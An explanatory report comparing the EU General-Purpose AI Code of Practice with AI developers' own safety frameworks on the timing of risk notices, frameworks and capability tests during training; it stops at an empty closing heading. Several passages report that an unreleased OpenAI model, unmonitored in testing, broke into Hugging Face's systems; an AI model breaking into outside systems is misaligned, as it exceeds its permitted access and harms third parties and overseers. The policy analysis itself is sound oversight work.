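# When AI developers must assess systemic risk: the EU Code of Practice compared with companies' own safety frameworks

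## The Code, the companies' own frameworks and the stages of a model's life

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of rules that the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. It helps developers of large AI models comply with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Under the Act, a general-purpose model is one that can do a wide range of tasks and that other firms can build into their own products, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice, which has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to every developer of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter ("the Code") applies only to the few developers whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. It sets out when in a model's life they must look for that risk.

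Three of these developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had already published their own policies on testing for severe risks in 2023 or 2024. Like the Code, these frameworks are voluntary, and the companies can rewrite them. Whether the Code makes companies assess risk earlier, or mainly records what they were already doing, depends on what each document requires and when.

### What the AI Act requires

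Article 3 of the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This threshold rises as the most advanced models improve. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through the products that rely on the models.

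Because capabilities are hard to measure before a model exists, Article 51 also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual additions and multiplications). The number of operations, or training compute, is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). For a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text, this gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^25, just over the threshold. Developers choose both numbers before training begins, so they can usually tell well in advance whether the presumption will apply. They may argue that a particular model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission may designate a model below it as posing systemic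 risk.

The experts who chaired the drafting doubted that this threshold would remain appropriate. In a statement that accompanies the English text of the Code in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote for only about 5 to 15 developers. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and urge the Commission to update the threshold, create a quick way to contest the presumption, or consider capabilities as well as compute. If the Commission does none of this, a timetable designed for a few very large laboratories will also apply to many smaller ones.

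Article 55 gives developers of models with systemic risk four duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and developers have two more years to comply for models already on the market by then; the Commission's enforcement powers followed on 2 August 2026.

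Article 55 requires incident reports "without undue delay" and covers risks from a model's development as well as from its release or use. But it does not specify how often to test, or at what point in training. The Code supplies those details.

### Who has signed

No developer has to follow the Code. Article 55 lets a company rely on it or show compliance by other adequate means, and the duties themselves bind signatories and non-signatories alike. The attraction of signing is convenience. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. When the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) opened the signing, it added that enforcement against signatories would focus on whether they keep to the Code. (The AI Office is the Commission department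 that supervises these models.)

In September 2026, the Commission's list had 21 companies that had signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are mostly smaller firms, such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Cohere and Pleias. Kroet (2025) reported about 26 initial signatories in August 2025, so the list has become shorter. The number of signatories is a poor measure of the Code's reach, because the safety chapter has no practical effect on a signatory without a covered model.

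xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. For the timing of risk assessment that puts it in the same position as Google or OpenAI; the European Commission will expect it to prove compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. Meta refused altogether, as Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the Code of Practice created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta therefore owes everything in Article 55 but has not accepted the Code's timetable. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

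### The companies' own frameworks

Anthropic published the first of these documents, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a "beta" version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds above which they would consider a risk intolerable. They also promised to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. This public promise came more than a year before the Code, but the phrase "as appropriate" left the companies to decide how much assessment to do during training.

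The frameworks share a basic logic. They set a capability threshold, test whether a model has reached it, and require a set of protections to be ready if it has. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, describes this logic in Anthropic's original policy. That policy defined levels of capability and, for each level, the safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk acceptable. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment.

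One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. For models at that level, Anthropic plans filters that screen conversations, access controls for trusted users who need exemptions, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security controls against theft of the model.

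Since version 3.0, of February 2026, the same document has kept thresholds and safeguards but loosened the original link between crossing a threshold and halting. It now separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

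OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework* (2025), from April 2025, focuses on three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each area, the company assesses models against levels named High and Critical. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, after it concluded that its coming model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and after another unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the framework dates from December 2023 and that OpenAI thinks it no longer fits the systems the company is building. But OpenAI still used the Critical level when it released Astra on 3 September (*Safety overview*, 2026), and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), of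 17 November, has the same structure of areas and levels. The 2025 version, or something close to it, seems to remain in use.

Anthropic's position is clearer. The policy page that Anthropic (2026) last updated on 2 December lists version 3.4 as the newest.

| Developer | Company framework | First published | Version and date | Position on the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Signed |
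| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | 2, 15 April 2025; rewrite announced August 2026 | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | 3, September 2025* | Signed, through Google |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | February 2025* | Refused |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | February 2025 (draft) | August 2025* | Signed |
| Mistral AI | Apparently none public by the end of 2025* | – | – | Signed |

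*\* Position in 2025; a later text would replace it.*

The asterisks matter because these documents change quickly. Anthropic's policy has had nine versions in under three years, five of them in 2026, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026) and the July update. By contrast, the Code's chairs suggested reviewing it about every two years, with emergency changes only in rare cases.

Mistral's row points to another difficulty with comparing the Code to published frameworks, which set out what companies have promised the public but not everything they have promised the regulator. The Code requires each signatory with a covered model to write a Safety and Security Framework, here called a Code Framework, and give it to the AI Office. The signatory need not publish it in full; the Future of Life Institute describes a duty to publish summaries where that helps to reduce risk. A company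 can therefore have a Code Framework and no public policy, or two documents that differ. Anthropic expects the latter, saying it will deal with legal requirements that exceed or differ from its policy "through separate documents".

### Five stages

Under the Code, developers should assess risk "along the entire model lifecycle". The company frameworks use different terms for the stages of that lifecycle, but five stages are enough to compare the frameworks with the Code.

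*Planning* runs from the decision to build a model to the start of training. The developer sets the model's size and computing budget, and so learns whether training is likely to take more than 10^25 operations.

*Training* covers the long first run on large amounts of data and the later rounds that turn the resulting model into a usable assistant or agent. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and reward. Dangerous abilities can appear during either stage.

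*Internal use* begins when the developer starts using the model for its own work, such as writing code or running experiments. Customers can't use the model yet, but it may already have access to valuable systems.

*Release* corresponds to what EU law calls placing on the market, which is when a developer first makes the model available in the EU. Company frameworks usually use the looser term deployment. Anthropic's policy, for example, sets different duties for public and internal deployment. If a developer launched a model in the United States in March and in the EU in April, a company rule about public deployment would apply a month before the Code's deadline.

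*The period after release* lasts as long as the model remains available. The developer may update it or connect it to new tools, and users discover things that the tests missed.

These stages overlap. Staff may be using an early copy of a model while its training continues, and the Code notes that development continues after a model reaches the market. Serious risk can also arise before release. The model that broke into Hugging Face was still in testing, and OpenAI was not monitoring it because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in Constantin, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

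### Testing, reporting and stopping

The question of when a developer must assess systemic risk can mean three things: when a test is due, when a report is due, and when a bad result requires the developer to stop something. The answers often differ within a single document and are easy to confuse.

The Code provides for both light evaluations and a full risk assessment. Light evaluations, which may be automated and need not meet the Code's full testing standards, take place at trigger points that the developer sets in advance. The Future of Life Institute's text of Measure 1.2 lists the possible bases for these points: time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the computing power used to run the model, or "affordances", meaning the tools and permissions it has. In the full assessment, the developer identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable.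 If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It must complete this process at least once before placing the model on the market. The Code therefore partly fixes the date of the full assessment but largely leaves the timing of light evaluations to the developer.

Reporting follows a separate schedule. The Code requires a Model Report before release, setting out one model's risks and safeguards for the AI Office. Anthropic has instead promised a public Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models together, and its policy explicitly says that these reports will not accompany each new model. The policy adds a separate analysis when the company publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. For certain internal models, the analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic determining that the model could pose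 significantly greater risks than earlier ones. The policy sets no date for making that determination, so it does not require testing within 30 days of first use.

A developer could run every test on time, publish alarming results and still carry on, because a duty to test or report does not by itself oblige it to stop. The Code addresses this in Measure 4.2. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories may proceed with development and deployment only when they have determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Each developer makes that determination itself, under criteria it has written. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether to continue development or deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with oversight of the company, must also approve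 the Risk Report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose.

In Astra's case, a test result delayed OpenAI's work and changed the safeguards, but did not prevent the model's release. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning intended to prepare models for deployment, as well as its largest training run. About two weeks after announcing this, the company released Astra, now rated Critical for cybersecurity, with protections against harmful cyber actions that OpenAI described as significantly stronger.

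## The first duties: notifying the Commission and writing a framework

The earliest deadline for a covered model comes from the AI Act itself, so it binds Meta, which did not sign the Code, as well as the companies that did. Under Article 52(1), a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model passes the compute threshold or "it becomes known" that the model will pass it. Signatories of the Code must then write a Code Framework and give it to the AI Office. Both duties can fall due during training, and the notice can fall due before training starts.

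### The two-week notice

The two weeks will usually start when the developer estimates the total compute that training will use. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the developer should make this estimate before the main training run begins. If the estimate reaches the threshold of 10^25 operations, the developer should notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most. The developer doesn't have to be certain, only able to reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to reach the threshold.

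The estimate can start from the model's design (parameters and tokens) or from the hardware. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed the chip achieves in practice. For example, 20,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that peak, perform 8 × 10^18 operations per second. They pass 10^25 operations after about 14.5 days, and 100,000 such chips do so in less than three days.

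By these figures, the notice may give the Commission little warning. If a developer with the larger cluster finished its estimate on the day training began and then took the full two weeks to notify, it would pass the threshold long before the Commission heard about the model. That would be hard to reconcile with the words "without delay". But the guidelines don't specify how long before training a developer must make its estimate, and a company can dispute when it knew from a provisional budget that it would pass the threshold.

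If the estimate falls below the threshold, the developer should keep monitoring its compute during training and for the rest of the model's life. A model that used 8 × 10^24 operations in its main run and another 3 × 10^24 in later reinforcement learning would reach 1.1 × 10^25, and the developer would have to notify the Commission as soon as it could foresee crossing the threshold.

The notice can be short. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* call in particular for the compute estimate, to two significant figures, and a description of how the developer arrived at it. They do not list test results or a planned release date. Developers send the notice through EU SEND, a secure document platform, according to the guidelines.

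A developer that wants an exemption has to supply much more information. It must show that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the guidelines call for information on the model's actual or expected capabilities, including forecasts of benchmark results. Oddly, a developer has to predict its model's abilities in the notice only if it is seeking an exemption. It can't rely on its safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce. The duties also continue while the Commission considers the request.

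### When a model's life begins

The Act requires developers to assess systemic risk throughout a model's lifecycle. According to the Commission, the lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the main run that builds the model's general abilities. Smaller experimental runs before it do not count. The lifecycle includes everything the same developer later does to the model, before or after release.

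Several commercial products can therefore legally count as one model. If a company trains a large base model and sells three successive versions of it, each with more reinforcement learning, the guidelines treat them as stages of a single model. The company would apparently have to submit only one notice for all three, so the AI Office could not rely on a new notice before each more capable version came out.

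Risk assessment should therefore also begin on the first day of the run. The guidelines allow a mix of ongoing measures and more thorough ones "at regular intervals and before key decisions". However, they also state that a model enters the systemic-risk category when it meets the legal condition. In a run of 5 × 10^25 operations, the presumption based on compute would apply only after a fifth of the run. The guidelines do not reconcile this later starting point with the first day of training. For the largest developers, the gap between the two lasts days, but for a smaller developer whose run ends just above the threshold, it could cover most of training. A further difficulty is that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

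The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle such questions. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a developer that chose the later starting point would be taking a risk.

The 2026 amendments changed none of this. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amends Article 50 and Article 56(6) but no provision between them. The two-week notice remains in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, and the Commission still offers the 18 July 2025 version of the guidelines.

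The threshold could still change, because the Commission can adjust it without amending the Act. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April the Commission had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months. A higher threshold would spare smaller developers the automatic notice and the deadlines that the Code attaches to it.

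### What the Code Framework must contain

According to the Future of Life Institute's text of Commitment 1, a Code Framework is meant to outline how a signatory ensures that the systemic risks from its models are "acceptable". Measure 1.1 requires the developer to include a general description of its methods for assessing and reducing risk, and to describe and justify its trigger points for light evaluations.

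The Framework must explain how the developer uses risk tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. These tiers are levels of danger comparable to the capability thresholds in company frameworks. The developer must outline the safeguards it would need for each tier. It must also disclose whether governments or other outsiders have a say in decisions to go ahead with a model, and how it will update the Framework.

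Finally, the Framework must show who is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) names four roles that a developer must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

The most unusual element is a forecast of when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its existing models has reached. The developer must make this estimate for each risk with defined tiers and state its assumptions and uncertainties. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys or on estimates made with other developers.

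OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its Code Framework, describes the risk tiers that such a forecast would cover. For biological and chemical risk, a Tier 2 model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats. A Tier 3 model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can use connected tools to carry out the whole process of engineering a threat itself. If OpenAI's best model were at Tier 2, the company would have to estimate when it will have a Tier 3 model. For example, it might estimate a 30% chance by the end of 2027 and a 70% chance by the end of 2029, and explain what growth in computing power those figures assume.

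The duty has two gaps. It covers only risks for which the developer has set tiers, and OpenAI lists none for harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference. It also leaves the developer nothing to forecast once a model reaches the top tier. OpenAI's scale for cyberattacks ends at Tier 3. The company rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, and if Astra also counts as Tier 3, OpenAI has no cyberattack tier to forecast until it adds a higher one.

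Outsiders may never see these estimates, though the AI Office is entitled to the unredacted Framework. OpenAI's summary has sections on risk tiers, external experts, responsibilities and updates, but none on trigger points or forecasts.

It is less clear how much detail the AI Office will receive on everything else. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has published a template for a hypothetical developer, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). In a revision from November 2025, METR marks which passages derive from the numbered items in Measure 1.1 and which derive only from the broader demand for a "high-level description". Two signatories could reasonably read that phrase differently and submit documents of very different depth.

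### The deadlines in practice

Under Measure 1.1, a developer must confirm its Code Framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission or two weeks before placing the model on the market, whichever comes first. Under Measure 1.4, it must then give the AI Office access to the framework within five business days of confirming it.

Suppose that a signatory without a Code Framework learns on 1 March 2027 that a planned run will pass the threshold, and that it intends to release the model in the EU on 1 June. If it uses all the time available at each step, the calendar looks like this:

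| Date in 2027 | What happens | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer learns that the run will pass the threshold | Article 52(1): the two weeks begin |
| 15 March | Last day to notify the Commission | Article 52(1): two weeks |
| 12 April | Last day to confirm the Code Framework | Measure 1.1: four weeks after notice |
| 19 April | Last day to share it with the AI Office | Measure 1.4: five business days |
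| 18 May | Outer limit for confirming the Framework, which has no effect here | Measure 1.1: two weeks before release |
| 1 June | Planned release | Full assessment complete |

The AI Office would have the Framework six weeks before release. But if the main training run started on 8 March and lasted six weeks, the AI Office might not receive the Framework until the run was ending. The Code calls for light evaluations throughout the lifecycle, yet a first-time signatory would not have to put its trigger points in writing until five weeks into that run.

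An earlier notice brings the other dates forward. A developer that notified the Commission on 3 March would have to confirm its Framework by 31 March and share it by 7 April. A new signatory that gives notice promptly therefore has less time to prepare, which creates a small incentive to delay.

The deadline of two weeks before release matters when a model passes the threshold late. If the developer notified the Commission on 15 March and planned to release the model on 19 April, it would have to confirm the Framework by 5 April and share it by 12 April, which would give the AI Office a week to read it before release.

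One Code Framework covers all of a signatory's models, so the natural reading is that a developer with a Framework confirmed for an earlier model has already met the Framework deadlines for the next one. Of the first three deadlines, only the notice on 15 March would remain. The developer must still keep the Framework up to date. If it has reason to believe that the new model will make the Framework inadequate, for instance because the model is likely to have materially different capabilities, it must review the Framework before the yearly review is due. It must share any update within five business days of confirming it, with a list of changes and the reasons for them, but Measure 1.3 sets no number of days for writing the update.

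The four-week deadline will therefore matter most to companies entering the field. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released covered models before and already have plans, and they are the first to judge whether those plans still fit.

Companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, have no deadline for writing a Framework under it. However, the Commission's list of documents for submission through EU SEND includes a report in which these companies explain how they intend to comply with the Act.

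### Does planning count as assessment?

Like the companies' own frameworks, the Code Framework is a plan for the whole company, but it has a new reader, the Commission. The notice is different, because none of the three leading developers' frameworks commits the company to telling a regulator that a large training run has begun. The schedule of Anthropic's Risk Reports, for example, does not depend on when training starts.

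Company frameworks can also be broader than the Act. OpenAI says that its Preparedness Framework, unlike the *Frontier Governance Framework*, does not depend on legal compute thresholds, so it could cover a small but dangerous model that the company would not have to report to the Commission.

The notice gives the Commission a model's expected size, which a developer can calculate without testing anything. Size is a weak guide to what the model will be able to do, so the notice is not a risk assessment. It is useful because it lets the AI Office ask questions while there is still time to act on the answers. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" that the AI Office has held with developers since 2025 about how they assess and reduce systemic risks.

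The Code Framework comes closer, because it requires a developer to forecast when its models will reach a higher tier. To do that, the developer has to consider what its models can do now and how fast they are improving, which is a form of risk assessment. But the forecast covers the company's future models in general. A developer could write a careful one without examining the model in training, and it might be months old by the time the next run starts.

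The plan's commitments on testing during training therefore matter more than its existence. Under the Code, signatories "will continuously" assess risk along the entire lifecycle. OpenAI's public summary is weaker. It states that risk assessment "may take place" throughout the lifecycle, including during development, and that the processes it describes apply to models OpenAI has deployed externally and "in some cases internally". The unredacted version may contain firmer commitments. If it does not, OpenAI could meet every deadline with a plan that leaves testing during training largely to the company's discretion.

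## Testing while a model is being trained

Under Measure 1.2 of the Code, testing during training depends mainly on the trigger points a developer chooses for its light evaluations. The Code sets no interval between these points, but the developer must justify them in its Code Framework. If it can do so, it may test every week or every six months, for example, or after each doubling or tenfold rise in compute.

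In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each specified how large an increase in compute would trigger new tests. Their current frameworks rely much more on judgement.

### From trigger point to full assessment

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose drafting Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led, gives six examples of what a trigger point can depend on. The simplest is time, such as testing every four weeks. A developer might also test each time the total training compute doubles, at a stage of development such as the end of the first long training run, or when user access is about to widen, for instance to another team in the company. A trigger point can also depend on the computing power used to run the model, because many models solve harder problems when given longer to work on them. Finally, a developer might test before giving the model new affordances,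 such as web browsing or the ability to run code.

These are only examples, and a developer may use one or more of them, or something else. But the points must be "appropriate", and the evaluations must take place "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release. A plan with no tests during training would be hard to reconcile with that wording, though a single test halfway through might be acceptable if the developer could justify it.

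Light evaluations are exempt from the standards in Appendix 3, such as those on rigour and qualified staff, so they can take little work. A developer could give a checkpoint (a saved copy of the unfinished model) a fixed set of biology questions and hacking exercises, use software to mark the answers and have a result the same day.

The developer must then consider the scores together with information about serious incidents and, once the model is on the market, what it learns from monitoring the model. On that basis, it either broadens or deepens its assessment, or carries out the full assessment. It must also take the results into account in its safeguards.

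Suppose a checkpoint correctly answers 70% of questions about laboratory work with viruses, and the company's previous model answered 40%. The developer could write harder questions and ask virologists to examine the answers, or it could begin the full assessment at once, perhaps months before release would require it. The Code doesn't specify how the developer must respond to a given score, or how quickly. The drafters also wanted scrutiny to be proportionate to the risk, and a signatory need not repeat earlier work that still fits the model.

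### The intervals companies once set

The early company schedules used effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computation. Under the definition in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, effective compute has risen by a factor of K if a new model performs as well on relevant tasks as the old one would have with K times its training compute. For example, if the last tested model used 10^25 operations and the new one used 2 × 10^25, but the new one performs as well as the old method would have with 4 × 10^25, effective compute has risen fourfold. A count of raw operations, like the one in the AI Act, would show only a doubling.

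Anthropic was the first to set an interval for these tests. In its original policy of September 2023, it committed to checking for warning signs of the next danger level while training a model. It would test after every fourfold rise in effective compute, according to SaferAI's *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, which compares the two companies' rules. It also had to test every three months. As a buffer, Anthropic meant the tests to give warning early enough that a model without warning signs would stay below the danger level through another sixfold rise in compute.

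OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set a shorter interval that December. OpenAI would test often enough to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough had occurred. The blogger Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, quotes a summary in which OpenAI promised these tests "during training runs". OpenAI also planned to test for the worst case, using versions of a model that had no safeguards and had been trained for a particular kind of misuse.

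In May 2024, Google DeepMind chose the widest testing intervals of the three. It said it was "aiming" to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples. The critique *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious* pointed out that this was not a commitment.

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. It argued that the extra days had improved the tests, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, it had not designed its tests to provide the sixfold buffer, because it could not confidently predict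 such buffers with its methods. Anthropic judged that the risk was minimal in every case.

The three-day delay matters little, but the problem with the buffer was more serious. Testing at each fourfold increase in compute is safe only if passing one test rules out danger until the next. Anthropic relied on rough predictions instead, and noted that capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale at the time.

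Version 2.2 kept the six-month interval. Anthropic would first run a preliminary assessment. It would then carry out a comprehensive assessment, ideally within about a month, if effective compute had risen fourfold since the last fully tested model or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. It used elapsed time for fine-tuning because it had no better way to measure the gains. Increases in compute counted cumulatively, so three successive increases of 1.6 times, or about 4.1 times in total, would require a comprehensive assessment.

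### A hundredfold rise under each rule

The practical difference between the rules is easiest to see in a single large training run. Suppose that the last tested model had an effective compute of 1 and the next will reach 100. A developer can double 1 six times before it passes 100, quadruple it three times and multiply it by six twice. If the run takes 100 days and effective compute grows by one unit a day, the tests fall on these days:

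| Rule | Days with a test | Number of tests | Days from last test to end of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold (OpenAI, 2023) | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | 6 | 36 |
| Fourfold (Anthropic, 2023) | 4, 16, 64 | 3 | 36 |
| Sixfold (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 6, 36 | 2 | 64 |
| The Code | At the trigger points the developer has justified | Not fixed | Not fixed |

Half of the tests under the twofold rule take place in the first eight days. None take place in the last five weeks, because compute rises by only 56% after day 64, which is less than the doubling that triggers a test. Anthropic's three-month limit would have added a test around day 90.

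The example also shows why quick tests are useful. If the developer began a month-long comprehensive assessment on day 4, the results would arrive on day 34. By then the model would have more than eight times the effective compute of the checkpoint tested.

Most new models improve on the last by less than a hundredfold. In the current version of its policy, Anthropic illustrates a normal year of progress with a threefold rise in compute and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, or ninefold in total. At that rate, the twofold rule would require a test about every 3.8 months, the fourfold rule every 7.6 months and the sixfold rule every 9.8 months. If the pace of progress doubled, to 81-fold a year, these intervals would halve. A calendar rule doesn't adjust to the pace of progress, although at the normal rate Anthropic's six-month limit would have required a test before its fourfold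 rule did.

SaferAI welcomed OpenAI's shorter interval because some abilities appear suddenly. It cited research in which in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, fully emerged over a fivefold increase in compute. If developers tested only at every sixfold increase, such an ability could begin to appear just after one test and be fully developed before the next. Testing at every fourfold increase would guarantee one test in between, though the ability might be barely visible at that point, and testing at every twofold increase would guarantee two.

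SaferAI thought that the risk from a model could also change over a threefold increase or less. If so, even a developer following the fourfold rule might miss the change until it was complete. A single example of a general ability doesn't show that dangerous abilities emerge as quickly, but it is a reason to doubt a buffer that assumes smooth progress. A signatory that wanted wide intervals under the Code would need to address it.

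### What replaced the intervals

OpenAI dropped the twofold rule in April 2025. Under its current Preparedness Framework, it will select "an appropriate checkpoint" to test during development if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before external release. Testing at this stage therefore depends on OpenAI first predicting danger, and it can predict wrongly, as it did when it underestimated the abilities of the model that broke into Hugging Face.

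The framework includes tests much like the Code's light evaluations. OpenAI calls them scalable evaluations, and they are automated tests with preset scores that indicate when a model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI can follow them with "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to elicit dangerous behaviour. The framework requires scalable evaluations before deployment but sets no schedule for them during training. OpenAI says it needs faster testing methods because advances in reasoning now let models gain new capabilities with less training. That also makes compute a less reliable guide to when a model needs testing.

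Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) now ties the company's checks to a stage of development. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, is the newest listed on the company's *Frontier Safety* page and replaces the September 2025 text. After completing a round of post-training, the training that follows the first long run, the company checks various checkpoints for a material change in capability. It compares them with the last version that had a full capability assessment, using facts such as the model's size and its results on general benchmarks. It "may" then run lightweight versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities.

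These checks are mainly for later versions of a model. A new frontier model must undergo a full capability assessment before its first external deployment, but for the long training run before that, the company promises only to manage risk "as appropriate". The framework does not require the company to test after any particular amount of compute or time.

Google DeepMind has kept the buffer as "alert thresholds", which are meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. It may test more often or change these thresholds if rapid progress makes the buffer too small. It may also revise a threshold after a model has reached it, if it concludes that the model is still far from the critical level. That makes sense when the original threshold was too cautious, but it also lets the company explain away a warning.

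Anthropic's policy now applies its regular deadlines to Risk Reports, which are due every three to six months. These reports must address whether the benefits of training and deploying its models justify the risks. However, they describe the situation at the time of publication, and a 100-day training run could begin and end between two reports. Anthropic also states that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

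Companies that rely on judgement rather than fixed intervals can test when they have a specific reason to, and they have time to do it properly. Fixed intervals can also encourage empty compliance. Zvi observed of OpenAI's 2023 framework that a company can easily make safety requirements worthless by treating them as boxes to tick. A poor test at every doubling would have satisfied the framework's twofold rule. But outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI chose an appropriate checkpoint, whereas they could have checked whether it had tested at every doubling.

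### The trigger points signatories have published

The Code could restore some of this precision, because each signatory must explain its trigger points to the AI Office, but the public may see much less. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has only a short paragraph on them, at the end of its section on Model Reports. OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time" conduct light evaluations. The two possible trigger points it gives are the release of an updated model and a reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed.

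Neither of the published trigger points is tied to a point in training. The second is also somewhat circular, because routine tests are supposed to find changes that nobody yet suspects. According to OpenAI, the test results help it decide whether it needs more safeguards or must update a Model Report. Under the Code, they are also meant to show when a full assessment should begin. The unredacted Framework may list more trigger points, but the published ones seem better suited to models already on the market.

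Anthropic addresses legal requirements outside its main policy, so that policy need not include its trigger points for the Code. It has published a separate framework for SB 53, a California law requiring frontier developers to disclose how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. In explaining that framework, Anthropic stresses that the law gives developers flexibility in how they carry out their safety measures.

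METR's template gives an example of a more detailed list. Its hypothetical developer tests each time effective compute doubles and after each phase of post-training. The developer also tests when the model shows new capabilities on benchmarks, and before giving new teams access to the model, giving the model new tools or using it for significant internal operations. METR does not present the template as a recommendation, and it leaves the justification for these points blank for each developer to fill in.

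Justifying the interval may be the hardest part. A developer could use SaferAI's argument about abilities that appear suddenly to defend a short interval, or Anthropic's experience with rushed tests to defend a long one, but neither is enough to justify a specific length.

Signatories also have an incentive to be vague about when they will test. In the regular reviews that the Code requires, at least yearly once a model is on the market, a signatory must record any failure to follow its own Framework and the reasons for it. A company that had promised tests every three months would have to record finishing three days late, while one that had promised tests "when appropriate" would probably have nothing to record. The duties to justify trigger points and to explain any change to them discourage this vagueness.

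### Can tests on an unfinished model mislead?

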